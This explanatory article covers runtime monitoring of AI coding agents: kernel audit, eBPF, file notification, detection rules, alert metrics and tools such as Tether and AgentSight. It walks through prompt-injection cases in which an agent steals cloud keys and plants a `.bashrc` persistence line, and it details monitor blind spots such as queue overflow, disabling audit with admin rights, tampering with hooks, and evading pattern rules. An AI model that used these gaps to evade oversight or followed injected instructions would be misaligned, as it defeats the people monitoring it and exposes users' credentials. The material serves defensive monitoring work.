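# Runtime monitoring of autonomous AI agents and the design of alerts

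## What runtime monitoring of AI agents does

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer. It can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), edit files and open network connections. It takes many such steps in a row towards a goal a person has set, usually with that person's permissions. Runtime monitoring means recording these actions while the agent works, picking out the risky ones and alerting a person or program that can intervene. Most of its vocabulary comes from intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that searches computer and network records for signs of attack.

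Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that the share of AI agents' tools that act directly, for example by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They argue that nobody yet has mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at scale.

### One action, from event to response

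Suppose a coding agent adds a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that a Linux shell runs whenever the user opens a new terminal. Software on the machine records the write as an event, which is a record of one action, with the time, program, file and user account. A detection rule is a written condition that produces an alert when events satisfy it. Here, the alert might come from the rule "a program that an agent started has changed a shell start-up file". An alert means only that a rule or model has matched, so it may be wrong, and this one contains nothing about why the agent changed the file.

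The next step is triage, in which a reviewer, either a person or another model, first decides whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate the alert. The reviewer opens the session, which is all the events from one agent's run on one task. If the new line only tells the shell where to find a program, the reviewer dismisses the alert. If the line starts an unknown program that the agent downloaded a minute earlier, the reviewer escalates the alert by passing it to someone with the authority to stop the activity. That person ends the agent's process, cancels any passwords or keys it could have read, and restores the file.

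According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's system for monitoring its own coding agents covered tens of millions of internal runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and two teams reviewed them. Many of these alerts occurred because staff were deliberately provoking the agents as a test. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is a useful check but covers only misbehaviour that a person noticed.

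A delay at any point in the chain lets the harm continue. Srikumar and Nguyen describe an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

### Logging, prevention and testing

A log becomes monitoring only when a rule, a model or a person examines it soon enough for someone to act. Investigators still want logs after an incident. This distinction predates AI agents. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's study for a customer with several large computers, describes an organisation that collected usage records every day, kept years of them on tape, and sent most of the resulting security reports to its data-processing staff. According to the study, such records were rarely complete and almost never suited to the security officers who needed them.

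Prevention stops an action whether or not anyone is watching. A sandbox, for instance, is an isolated environment that keeps the agent's tools from reaching the rest of the machine or the network, and a permission check refuses actions outside a fixed list. Monitoring is still useful to people who can build a good sandbox, partly because sandboxes need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since someone must configure each new capability. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that constraints work only against failures people can predict and that monitoring exists for the rest, but this overstates monitoring's advantage, because a person also has to write a detection rule in advance, with some failure in mind. A stronger reason is that a mistaken alert does less harm than a mistaken block. A sandbox that forbade every change to `.bashrc`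 would break a good deal of legitimate work, whereas a rule that flags such changes takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

While testing before deployment examines an agent on tasks that the testers chose, monitoring examines what it does on real tasks, with real files and web pages that strangers wrote. Srikumar and Nguyen point to two products with failures that their makers' safety testing did not prevent. Hidden text on a web page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract login details, and a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker obtain a user's sensitive files by sending an email.

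### Monitors that observe and monitors that hold

An observing monitor examines actions after they have happened, while the agent carries on. A holding monitor keeps an action from taking effect until there is a verdict on it. It examines what *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls a "candidate action", which the system is about to execute but a monitor can still block before it has any external effect. The paper uses "action" only for events that change something outside or matter for security. Other events pass without mediation and serve as context.

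Observing an agent does not delay it, so the analysis can be slow and thorough, but the harm may be complete before the analysis is. *Cadence* (2026), a work on guiding coding agents, says that a severe mistake can grow into an unrecoverable failure before an inspection running alongside the agent ends. OpenAI's internal monitor observes in this way, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that lower delay might eventually allow checks before an action.

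The simplest holding monitor is a person who approves actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file, but Anthropic found that users stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Its "auto mode" replaces the user with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky and lets the safe ones proceed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*, the agent looks for another route when the classifier blocks an action, and the system goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's own tests. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that 1,053 testers caught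 13.6% of the dangerous commands that the experimenters had planted, while the classifier caught 89%. The gap is wide, but the figures deserve some caution because they are second-hand and come from a vendor's study of its own product.

Holding a command for approval is difficult because the text of a command often does not reveal its effects, and running the command to find out may do the damage. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that lets the command run but holds back its effects. The monitor executes each command on a disposable layer over the file system, traces the program's requests to the operating system, and intercepts its network traffic. If the policy permits everything the command did, the monitor makes the file changes permanent and forwards the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

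In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, overwrites it with a confidential inventory, and then uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks anything. Tether tells them apart because it attaches a sensitivity label to each file and carries the label along when data moves from one file to another.

On two benchmarks of coding tasks, some with an attack as a side task, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The perfect score excludes runs that touched things the tracing could not follow, such as databases and background programs, though Sistla and colleagues say the monitor can detect and block those at the boundary. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about where data may flow. Those attacks presumably include an agent deliberately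 writing a flaw into the program it is repairing, and holding the command longer would not help stop that.

A mistaken verdict also does more harm when the monitor holds actions than when it only observes them, because it stops somebody's legitimate work rather than wasting a reviewer's time.

### Where the ideas come from

The 1980 study from James P. Anderson Co. already proposed collecting records of computer use, establishing the normal range for each user, and looking for departures from it. Its basic unit was the job or session, a continuous period of use with a clear beginning and end. Dorothy Denning turned this plan into a general model of intrusion detection that used statistics to find abnormal behaviour. She presented the model in 1986 and published it in a journal in 1987. It led to an early working system at the research institute SRI International, which combined statistical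 profiles of users and machines with written rules for known kinds of intrusion.

The two main detection methods follow that pairing. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines signature-based detection as comparing events with patterns of known threats. This method is simple and works well against known attacks, but it misses slightly altered versions of them. A signature for a malicious file called `freepics.exe`, for example, misses the same file renamed `freepics2.exe`. Anomaly-based detection compares events with a profile of normal activity, so it can catch new attacks, but it also produces many false alarms. A monthly maintenance job that moves large files may trigger an alert merely because it did not run during the training period. If the profile keeps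 updating itself, an attacker can also increase harmful activity slowly enough that it becomes part of the profile.

According to the handbook, a prevention system differs from a detection system only in that it can also try to stop what it has found. These definitions are still sound, but the guidance around them is dated. NIST published a draft revision of Scarfone and Mell's guide in 2012 but never finished it, and later retired the draft because the comments it had received no longer fitted current technologies and threats.

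### What changes when the actor is an agent

Classical intrusion detection is most likely to catch people who are not authorized to use the system. James P. Anderson Co. ranked users inside a system by how hard their misuse is to detect. A masquerader, who works under a stolen identity, is the easiest to detect because his activity adds to the real user's and tends to occur at odd hours or in odd amounts. A legitimate user who abuses his access is harder to detect because his records need not look abnormal. The company acknowledged that small abuses, such as printing Snoopy calendars, would escape detection altogether. A user who has seized enough control of the machine to keep his actions out of the records is the hardest to detect.

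An agent starts out as a legitimate user with a valid account and an assigned task, so opening a file or running a program is weak evidence of misuse.

A coding agent's harmless work looks like an attack. Programmers and their agents routinely read configuration files, handle passwords and keys, install software from the internet and connect to distant machines, and a thief inside the system would do much the same. A profile of normal behaviour for a coding agent therefore already contains most of the steps of a theft. Scarfone and Mell warn that anomaly detection gives many false alarms in diverse and fast-changing environments, and a software team using several agents is surely such an environment.

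An agent can finish several steps while a person is still reading the alert about the first one, and it can work through the night. So when a monitor only observes, people will often begin triaging its alerts after the session has ended.

### A session with two explanations

A coding agent is assigned to repair a failed deployment, which is an unsuccessful attempt to put a new version of a program into service. Its session contains five events of interest.

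| | Event | Details in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads a configuration file | `deploy/config.yaml` |
| 2 | The agent reads a credentials file | A file that holds the keys to a cloud account |
| 3 | The agent installs a package | `deploy-tools`, from a public collection of software |
| 4 | The agent edits a shell start-up file | One new line in `.bashrc` |
| 5 | The agent connects to an outside host | An address outside the company's network |

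In the harmless story, the deployment failed because the program that connects to the cloud provider was out of date. The agent reads the configuration to see which account the deployment uses, and checks that the credentials file contains the key for that account. It installs the current version of the program, adds a line to `.bashrc` so the shell can find it, and connects to the provider to try the deployment again.

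In the harmful story, an attacker has hidden an instruction in the configuration file, and the agent follows it as if the user had written it, which is called prompt injection. The agent takes the keys from the credentials file and installs a package that the attacker published. The new line in `.bashrc` starts the attacker's program every time the user opens a terminal, even after the agent's session ends. The last connection sends the keys to the attacker's server. The agent may well repair the deployment too, and then the user sees a finished task and has no reason to complain.

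The table fits both explanations equally well. Finer details distinguish them, such as who published the package, what the new line contains and who owns the host, but a monitor can use these details only if they were recorded.

### Four measures of a monitor

Every session is either harmful or harmless, and it either produces an alert or does not. That gives four counts.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
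| **Harmful session** | *a* (correct alert) | *b* (missed harm) |
| **Harmless session** | *c* (false alarm) | *d* (correct silence) |

Recall is the share of harmful sessions that produce an alert, *a* / (*a* + *b*). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that produce an alert, *c* / (*c* + *d*). Precision is the share of alerts that come from harmful sessions, *a* / (*a* + *c*), counting at most one alert per session. The base rate is the share of all sessions that contain a harmful action, (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). It describes the agents and their surroundings, not the monitor.

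A looser rule catches more harm (higher recall) but also raises more false alarms (a higher false-positive rate). Scarfone and Mell observe that many organisations accept the extra false alarms, and the extra work of sorting them, to miss less harm.

The worked examples assume that an organisation runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and that 2 of them are harmful. Both figures are invented and don't indicate how often real agents do harm. They give *a* + *b* = 2, *c* + *d* = 9,998 and a base rate of 0.02%. With only 2 harmful sessions a day, daily recall can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so one day's results are very weak evidence of how good the monitor is.

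Test sets contain a high proportion of attacks. Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether on 199 adversarial and 218 harmless runs from one benchmark, and on 145 adversarial and 1,372 harmless runs from the other, so the base rates were about 48% and 10%. Researchers need that many attacks to measure recall. But precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor, so it will be much higher in such a test than in an organisation where harm is rare.

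## What process and file events show

The choice of records limits a monitor's recall. If a tenth of harmful sessions leave no trace of the harm in the records, no rule can raise recall above 90% except by chance. Records can come from the operating system, which carries out the agent's actions, or from the agent software, which requests them.

### System calls

A program must make a system call to open a file, start another program or use the network. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and checks permissions. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the "fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel".

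Suppose the agent repairing the failed deployment runs `cat deploy/config.yaml` to print the configuration file. The agent's shell calls `fork` to copy itself, and the copy calls `execve` to become `cat`. `cat` opens the file with `openat`, fetches the contents with `read` and prints them with `write`. Each running program is a process with its own number and a parent process that started it. A program calls `connect` to start a network connection.

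Even this short command causes more calls than these, because `cat` has to load shared code before it can start. Compiling a large program causes many more. Monitors therefore usually record only some kinds of call, mostly those that start programs, open files and make connections.

### The Linux audit system

The Linux kernel's audit system records the system calls that an administrator chooses. The administrator loads rules, such as "record every attempt to open this file for writing", and a background program called `auditd` saves the resulting events to a log.

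Red Hat's *Understanding Audit Log Files* explains one event field by field. A user ran `cat` on the remote-login service's configuration file, and the kernel denied access. The event consists of four records with the same timestamp and serial number. One record contains the system call, its failure, the program `/bin/cat`, its process and parent process IDs, and the user. The others contain the user's working directory, the file's path, owner and permissions, and the full command line.

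The user fields are less helpful with agents than with people. A login ID stays the same when a user switches accounts, so an investigator can find out who was acting as administrator. But an agent started from a user's terminal inherits that user's login ID, so its events look like the user's own. The log's session number identifies a login session, which may include several agent runs as well as commands the user typed.

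Audit rules for files do not track `read` and `write` calls. According to *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the tool that loads the rules, those calls would overwhelm the logs, so the kernel checks the kind of access a program requested when it opened the file. An audit event for `.bashrc` therefore shows that a program opened the file for writing, but not what it wrote or whether it wrote anything.

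### eBPF programs

eBPF is a technology for loading small programs into a running kernel and attaching them to chosen points in its code. Whenever execution reaches such a point, the small program runs. It can read the arguments of the current call and the identity of the process, and then drop the event or pass it to a monitor outside the kernel. The kernel checks each program before loading it to make sure that it cannot crash the machine.

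*Runtime Security Monitoring with eBPF* describes a monitor that Fournier, Afchain and Baubeau built this way at the software company Datadog. They found that most of the load on a machine comes from passing events out of the kernel and processing them outside it, so the monitor uses its rules to determine which events it can drop early. The remaining events include the full path of the file, the user, the container and all the processes that led to the current one. The developers chose these fields, and another eBPF monitor may collect far fewer.

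A monitor can attach at the entry to a system call, which is convenient because the entry changes little between kernel versions. However, the arguments there can be incomplete, and a program can sometimes change them after the monitor has read them. Linux also has several calls that open a file, so a monitor that covers only the common ones will miss some activity. Data collected deeper in the kernel are more reliable, but the code there changes between versions, so a monitor may fail to attach after an update. Datadog's monitor checks at start-up that its essential programs are in place.

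### File notification and integrity checking

A program can also ask Linux to notify it when something happens to a file or directory. The older interface for this is inotify. Its notices contain the kind of event and, for a watched directory, the name of the file. They don't identify the user or process that caused the event, as *inotify(7)* warns, so the notice for a change to `.bashrc` is the same whether the agent, the user or an installer made it. Many legitimate programs open files such as `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts. Fournier and colleagues describe how a security team that receives alerts about such a file without this information cannot interpret them and eventually stops looking at them.

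inotify has other gaps. A watch on a directory does not extend to its subdirectories, so the monitor has to add a watch for each new one, and files may appear there before it does. Changes that another machine makes on a shared network drive produce no notice. Neither do changes through memory mapping, a technique by which a program edits a file as if it were part of its own memory.

A newer interface, fanotify, also reports the ID of the process that triggered the event. It can make a program wait until the monitor allows or denies access to a file, so a holding monitor can be built on it. Like inotify, it misses some activity on network drives and through memory mapping. A short command may also end before the monitor looks up its process ID. According to *fanotify(7)*, if the monitor closes its connection to the kernel while requests are waiting, the kernel allows them all, so they also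 go through if the monitor crashes.

File integrity checking detects changes without relying on notices. A program computes a checksum for each important file, a short value that changes when the contents change, and stores the results as a baseline. Later it computes the checksums again and compares them. This catches lasting changes made by any route, including memory mapping and writes from other machines, but it identifies only the file's path and the two checks between which it changed. If a check runs daily at 6:00 a.m., and an agent changes `.bashrc` at 2:00 p.m. and restores it at 2:20, the checksums match. The comparison also can't detect an agent reading a credentials file, because reading doesn't change the contents.

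The personal blog codeshrew extends the idea to other parts of the machine with a daily script that compares open network ports and enabled background services with saved lists. The check takes little effort and can find things an agent has left behind, though it may find them up to a day late.

| Source | Program and arguments | Parent process | Path | User | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux audit | Yes | Number only | As the program gave it, plus the working directory | Yes | Yes |
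| eBPF | Optional | Optional, up to the full ancestry | Complete, if the monitor attaches deep enough | Optional | Optional |
| inotify | No | No | Name within the watched directory | No | No |
| fanotify | Process number only | No | Through a reference to the file | No | No |
| Integrity check | No | No | Yes | No | Only the interval between checks |

### Lost events and incomplete paths

Events wait in a queue until the monitor reads them. Grubb's *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)* notes that the audit system's default queue holds 64 events, and that bursts of activity can overflow it.

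Agents cause such bursts whenever they compile or install something. Suppose, for illustration, that a build produces 5,000 matching events a second and `auditd` can save 4,000. The queue grows by 1,000 events a second, so its 64 places fill in 0.064 seconds. If the kernel then discards the excess, each event, including any that matters, has roughly a 20% chance of being lost until the burst ends. A queue of 8,000 places would take eight seconds to fill, which is enough for a short burst but not for a long build.

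An administrator can set the audit system to stay silent, print a warning or halt the machine on overflow. *auditctl(8)* suggests that secure environments will probably want to halt it, though few software teams would accept a machine that might stop during a large build. A less disruptive option is to raise an alert when the audit system's count of lost records increases. inotify and fanotify always put an overflow notice in the queue. The monitor can then rescan the files, which shows their present state but not what happened to them in the meantime.

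File paths can cause failures that are harder to notice. A program may request `../config.yaml`, which refers to different files depending on the program's working directory. A rule for `/home/ana/.bashrc` will not match an event that gives the path only as `.bashrc`. The audit system records the working directory separately so that an analyst can reconstruct the full path. Links complicate this by giving one file several names, and a path inside a container differs from the path of the same file on the host. Fournier and colleagues found that an eBPF program cannot reliably resolve these differences at the entry to a system call, so their monitor takes the path from the kernel's record of the file tree instead.

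### Attributing events to one agent

A busy machine produces events from many programs. Monitors usually pick out those of one session by using the process tree, which is the agent's process and every process it started, directly or through others. Program names are not enough, because agents, editors and people all use tools such as `node`, `python3` and `git`.

Vector Institute's *Runtime security for AI agents* describes how its monitor, Vigil, tracks an agent's process tree. When a program with the agent's name starts, Vigil adds its process ID to a watch list. When a listed process starts another, Vigil adds the new ID. When a process ends, Vigil removes its ID because the kernel will reuse it.

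The monitor has to trace processes back to the agent while they are running. If a parent process ends before its children, Linux assigns the children to process number 1, and anyone who reconstructs the process tree afterwards will find no link to the agent. Datadog's monitor avoids this by keeping its own copy of the ancestry.

Control groups can also link a process to its agent session. A control group is a set of processes that the kernel manages together, and container software uses these groups to build containers. A new process joins its parent's group and stays there after the parent ends, so if every agent run has its own container, the group identifies the session. Fournier and colleagues warn against looking up the group after the event, since a short-lived process may be gone by then.

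Both methods fail when the agent causes a process outside its tree to act. An agent can schedule a job that the scheduler starts hours later as its own child. It can also ask a running service, such as the container manager, to start a program. If it logs in to a remote machine, the local tree ends at the login program and the commands run in a tree on the other machine.

The new line in `.bashrc` leads to the same problem. The write happens in the agent's process tree, but the program that the line starts the next morning belongs to the user's terminal. Vector Institute counts scheduled jobs and remote-login services among the noise that Vigil's filter removes. Removing scheduled jobs is right unless the agent created them. A monitor can still record the agent handing work over, because that happens inside the tree. codeshrew's audit rules cover several places where this can happen, including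 job schedules, background services, system-wide shell start-up files and the file through which programs send commands to Docker, a common container service.

### Records made inside the agent software

Attribution is much easier inside the agent software. The language model produces tool calls, which are structured requests such as "run this command" or "edit this file", and the software carries them out. The software can log each call with the session and the user's prompt. Some agents also support hooks, which are programs that the software runs at fixed points, such as before each tool call.

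Prempti is an experimental tool built on such a hook by the team behind Falco, an established open-source monitor that applies rules to system calls. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Falco, the hook sends every tool call to Falco before the agent executes it. The event contains the tool's name, the command, the file path and the working directory. Falco checks the event against its rules, and the call then goes ahead, fails with an explanation to the agent, or waits for the user's decision. Prempti also has a mode that only logs the results, and CNCF recommends starting with it to learn what the agent normally accesses.

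Prempti needs no administrator rights and works on Linux, macOS and Windows. Its main limit is that it handles the tool calls an agent declares but not the system calls that follow. In CNCF's example, an agent writes, compiles and runs a malicious program. Prempti records the commands to compile `main.c` and run `./main`, but not what `main` does to the machine.

Beacon, an open-source tool from Asymptote Labs, collects records from several agents in one format. According to Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon*, it configures Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to export their activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for programs to report on their own operation. In the Cursor editor, it installs hooks that record prompts, commands, approval decisions and file edits, as far as Cursor makes them available. Beacon does not monitor the kernel or processes. By default it keeps everything it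 collects, including the text of prompts, so a company that uses it also gets a detailed record of its programmers' work. Administrators can remove prompts, command output and the text of edits from the log, but an investigator may later need them.

A single tool call can start several processes. Sysdig, which sells kernel-level monitoring, says that about seven processes run for each action in an agent's log. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports the figure from a product announcement and does not say how many agents or tasks it covers. The order of magnitude is plausible, since installing one package can start a downloader, an unpacker and several scripts. But most of the extra processes are presumably harmless parts of the action the agent declared.

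Sysdig's technology chief argues that a disagreement between an agent's report and its actions counts as a detection. Alerting on every such disagreement would produce a great many false alarms, because the two records differ in detail at almost every step. A narrower comparison is more useful. If the log contains "run the tests" but the kernel records show the test program opening a file of cloud keys, a reviewer should look at the difference.

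### AgentSight: linking the two records

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of record without changing the agent. Because the agent encrypts its messages to the model before sending them over the network, AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the encryption library's send and receive functions. These probes copy each prompt before encryption and each response after decryption. Other probes record when processes start, open files and make connections. A filter in the kernel follows the agent's process tree and drops events from all other processes.

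AgentSight then links the model's responses to the events in three ways. It uses the process tree to connect an event to the agent, even when several other processes lie between them. It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response. It also compares the text of the response with the arguments of the system calls. If a response contains a command to download a file from a certain address, and 200 milliseconds later a process in the agent's tree starts with that address as its argument, all three methods support the link, and the evidence is about as strong as this kind of evidence can be.

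The paper's claim that these signals "definitively establish causal relationships" is too strong. Two commands that run in parallel can fall into the same time window. If the agent starts a script that opens a connection ten minutes later, the time window no longer helps, and the address may never have appeared in a response.

AgentSight then turns the linked events into a log and gives it to another language model with instructions to act as a security analyst. That model writes an assessment and a confidence score.

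Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an agent that was asked to download and build a C program. The project's instructions directed the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which got the agent to read `/etc/passwd` and send it to an outside server as a supposed build step. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The analysing model gave the session a high attack score because the actions did not fit the agent's task.

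The other two case studies concern waste rather than attacks. In one, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and AgentSight identified the loop from its unusual resource use. In the other, six coding agents worked on the same project, and 3,153 merged events showed that some lost time waiting for each other's files.

Running AgentSight lengthened the agent's work by 2.9% on average over three tasks.

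| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The individual slowdowns behind that average ranged from almost nothing to nearly 5%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without it, and a model's response time varies between runs, so a difference of one second in 22 may be partly chance. The measurements also exclude the overhead of the analysing model. Still, the recording itself seems to add little enough overhead for ordinary use. It is much less clear how well AgentSight detects attacks, because one successful detection is weak evidence about recall and the study reports no false-positive rate.

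### How far kernel records can be trusted

The case for relying on kernel records depends on three claims: every effect of an agent passes through the kernel, the agent cannot alter the record, and the record alone is enough to judge the action. Zheng and colleagues and Sysdig both defend versions of the first two claims. Neither accepts the third, so both add data from inside the agent.

**Nearly every effect an agent has on its own machine passes through the kernel.** A program that edits a file through memory mapping must first ask the kernel to open and map it, although the kernel then doesn't receive a separate call for each change. Kernel events reveal less about effects on other machines. When an agent deletes a database at a cloud provider, the local kernel handles an encrypted message to the provider's address, and that message may look much like one that lists the database's contents.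 A monitor needs the cloud provider's logs to see such effects. If the model's provider also runs some of the tools on its own servers, such as a web search, those actions never reach the local kernel.

Whether an agent can tamper with the record of its actions depends on its privileges. Sysdig claims that a compromised or rogue agent cannot reach its kernel record, and Zheng and colleagues call their recording points "tamper-proof". Those descriptions are reasonable for an agent with an ordinary user account, as long as the kernel has no exploitable flaw. Many agents have more power than that. codeshrew discusses giving an agent administrator rights to repair a web server, and an administrator can switch the audit system off with one command, although *auditctl(8)* describes a setting that locks the configuration until the machine restarts. Fuhriman (2026), whose employer sells protection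 against such attacks, says in *MITRE's New Framework* that a sufficiently privileged attacker can also corrupt eBPF monitors while they run. Sending events to another machine immediately preserves those recorded before any tampering, but it cannot guarantee that later ones are accurate.

An agent without special privileges can still influence the audit log, because it chooses file names and the text of commands. Red Hat explains that the audit system encodes command lines so that users cannot interfere with the program that reads the log. An agent can also generate so many events that the queue overflows, which may happen accidentally during an ordinary build.

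Even so, kernel monitoring has an advantage over Prempti, which runs without administrator rights. An agent under the same user account could probably stop Prempti or change its settings unless something else prevented this. CNCF lists rules against tampering with hooks among Prempti's defaults, which suggests its developers take the risk seriously.

The weakest claim is that the record is sufficient to judge the action. Zheng and colleagues point out that, in system calls alone, an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same as a compromised agent writing a malicious one. Adding the prompt and the model's responses helps when an action plainly has nothing to do with the task, as when a build sends out the list of user accounts. It helps less in the deployment session, where a careful engineer might also have read the credentials and contacted an outside host. The model's stated reason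 for an action may also be wrong or may repeat an attacker's cover story.

The five events of that session show how the deciding details are spread over different records.

| Event | Kernel record | Agent software's record | Deciding detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the configuration | Program, path, user and time | The tool call, and the file's text if the log keeps output | Whether the text contains a hidden instruction |
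| Reads the credentials | The same fields, even if a script reads the file | The tool call, if it names the file | Where the keys go next |
| Installs a package | The installer and every process it starts | One command | Who published the package |
| Edits `.bashrc` | A program opened the file for writing | The new line, if the agent used its editing tool | What the new line starts |
| Connects to a host | Address and port | The command, if it names the host | Who owns the host and what the agent sent |

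Neither record includes the package's publisher or the host's owner. Someone has to look these up in outside sources, preferably while the session is still running, because an attacker can withdraw a package or abandon an address within hours.

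## Rules that judge a single event

The simplest detection rules judge each event by its own fields, without using earlier events. They therefore work well when an action is suspicious in itself, but poorly when its meaning depends on what the user asked for or what happened next.

### The parts of a rule

A rule has a condition, which describes the events that match, and often some exceptions for known harmless cases. It also has a severity, which helps reviewers decide which alerts to open first, and a message, which the monitor fills in with details from the event. In plain pseudocode, a rule for an agent that reads a credentials file might look like this:

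```
RULE      agent process reads a credentials file
WHEN      the event is "file opened for reading"
  AND     the process is in an agent's process tree
  AND     the path is ~/.aws/credentials, ~/.ssh/id_* or any file named .env
EXCEPT    the program is "aws" and the path is ~/.aws/credentials
SEVERITY  high
MESSAGE   {program} read {path} in session {session}; parent process {parent}
```

The exception is for `aws`, Amazon's command-line program for its cloud service. It opens the credentials file whenever it needs to log in, so without the exception most ordinary uses of it would produce an alert. The exception lowers recall somewhat, because an agent can use `aws` to print the keys.

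Suppose that the agent in the deployment session uses `cat` to print `~/.aws/credentials`. The rule gives these results for the five events:

| | Event | Why it matches or not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads `deploy/config.yaml` | The path is not on the list | No alert |
| 2 | Reads the credentials file | Every part of the condition holds, and `cat` is not an exception | Alert |
| 3 | Installs `deploy-tools` | The event is a program starting | No alert |
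| 4 | Edits `.bashrc` | The program opened the file for writing | No alert |
| 5 | Connects to an outside host | The event is a network connection | No alert |

The reviewer receives "cat read ~/.aws/credentials in session 4127; parent process bash". The message is the same in the harmless and the harmful story, although it is a false alarm in the harmless one. If a script inside the new package also opens the credentials file, the rule produces a second alert, because the script belongs to the agent's process tree too.

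Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) is a published rule for the same purpose, from a company that sells security-monitoring software. It triggers when a listed program, such as `claude`, `cursor` or `codex`, accesses a listed file, such as `credentials`, `logins.json` or `.bashrc`. It makes an exception for a settings file that many Windows applications keep. The rule has a high severity rating and a risk score of 73, and an attached guide suggests what a reviewer should check, such as whether the agent opened several sensitive directories in a row.

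The rule checks the name of the program that opened the file but not which programs launched it, so it can match when Claude Code opens the credentials file itself but not when Claude Code runs `cat` to read it. On Linux, Elastic's software supplies the rule only with events for newly created files, so the rule would miss the read in the deployment session either way. The rule's description mentions private keys for logging in to remote machines, but its list of file names omits them. Elastic's January 2026 version also lacked Windsurf, OpenCode and other agents that the current version includes, and someone has to keep adding new agents to the list.

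A rule can instead recognise agents by their behaviour. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes one that flags any interpreter, such as Python, that has an encrypted connection open and a shell among its children or grandchildren. The paper's test set also contains scripts that have the same process trees as agents and open the same kind of connection, but to a package registry instead of a language model. The rule has no field that distinguishes these scripts from agents.

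Exceptions are just as easy to get wrong. codeshrew's rule for reads of private login keys exempts five programs, including `sudo` and the remote-login server `sshd`, but not the ordinary client `ssh`. A programmer could trigger an alert every time they send code to a shared repository over `ssh`. The rule also isn't limited to agents, so it covers key reads by people using the machine.

### Patterns, allowlists and baselines

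Many published rules describe a known bad pattern. A Prempti rule published by CNCF blocks commands that feed text straight into a shell, a common way to run a malicious script from the internet. It searches the command for fragments such as `| bash` and `| sh`. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a security exercise at Uber in which the attacker told an agent to run `curl | python3`, which does the same thing with Python and contains none of the listed fragments. The rule as printed would, however, block `curl` followed by `| sha256sum`, which computes the checksum of a download, because it contains `| sh`.

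A change of task does not affect a pattern rule unless the new task legitimately includes the pattern, which happens often when the pattern is broad. For example, Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* matches compilation by processes that an agent started, which is routine for a coding agent.

An allowlist rule lists what is permitted and alerts on everything else. The codeshrew network rule permits connections to six ports, including 443, the port for encrypted web traffic, so it would permit a connection to an attacker's server on that port. A list of permitted hosts would be stricter. But an agent that repairs a deployment one day and compares graphics libraries the next needs different hosts each day, so the list will either grow until it permits nearly everything or produce alerts on every new task.

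One solution is to write a new allowlist for each task. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions, cites Conseca, a system that does this automatically. The quality of such a policy depends on how well the system predicts what the task will require. Prempti's default rules include a cruder boundary that also changes with the work. Under these rules, Prempti records or asks about file access outside the session's project directory. The agent could then read `deploy/config.yaml` freely, while access to the credentials file or `.bashrc` would still draw attention.

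Baseline rules flag events that differ from past activity. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* monitors the files that determine which plugins and outside tools an agent loads. It alerts when a program changes one of these files for the first time in the rule's history window. Elastic warns that new but legitimate changes will trigger it.

When an agent's task changes daily, comparing its actions with a short history produces many false alarms, a common problem in anomaly detection. A longer history reduces them, but if it includes a legitimate read of the cloud keys, a theft of the keys the following week looks like a repetition.

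A new model or a new version of the agent software can make a baseline unreliable even when the tasks stay the same. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of detector on sessions of Claude Code and then applied them to a different agent. Three still worked well. The fourth fell to a score of 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, mainly because it relied on the number of temporary files. Claude Code had created some in every session, while the other agent created none in 57% of sessions. These detectors were trained on labelled attacks as well as harmless work, but a baseline built only from harmless work would presumably be at least as sensitive to such differences between agents.

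### What one event leaves open

The credentials event is consistent with both accounts of the deployment session. The user's request might help distinguish them, but a file event does not include it. Li and colleagues make this point about ordinary security software, which records that an agent wrote a file but not the prompt that led to it.

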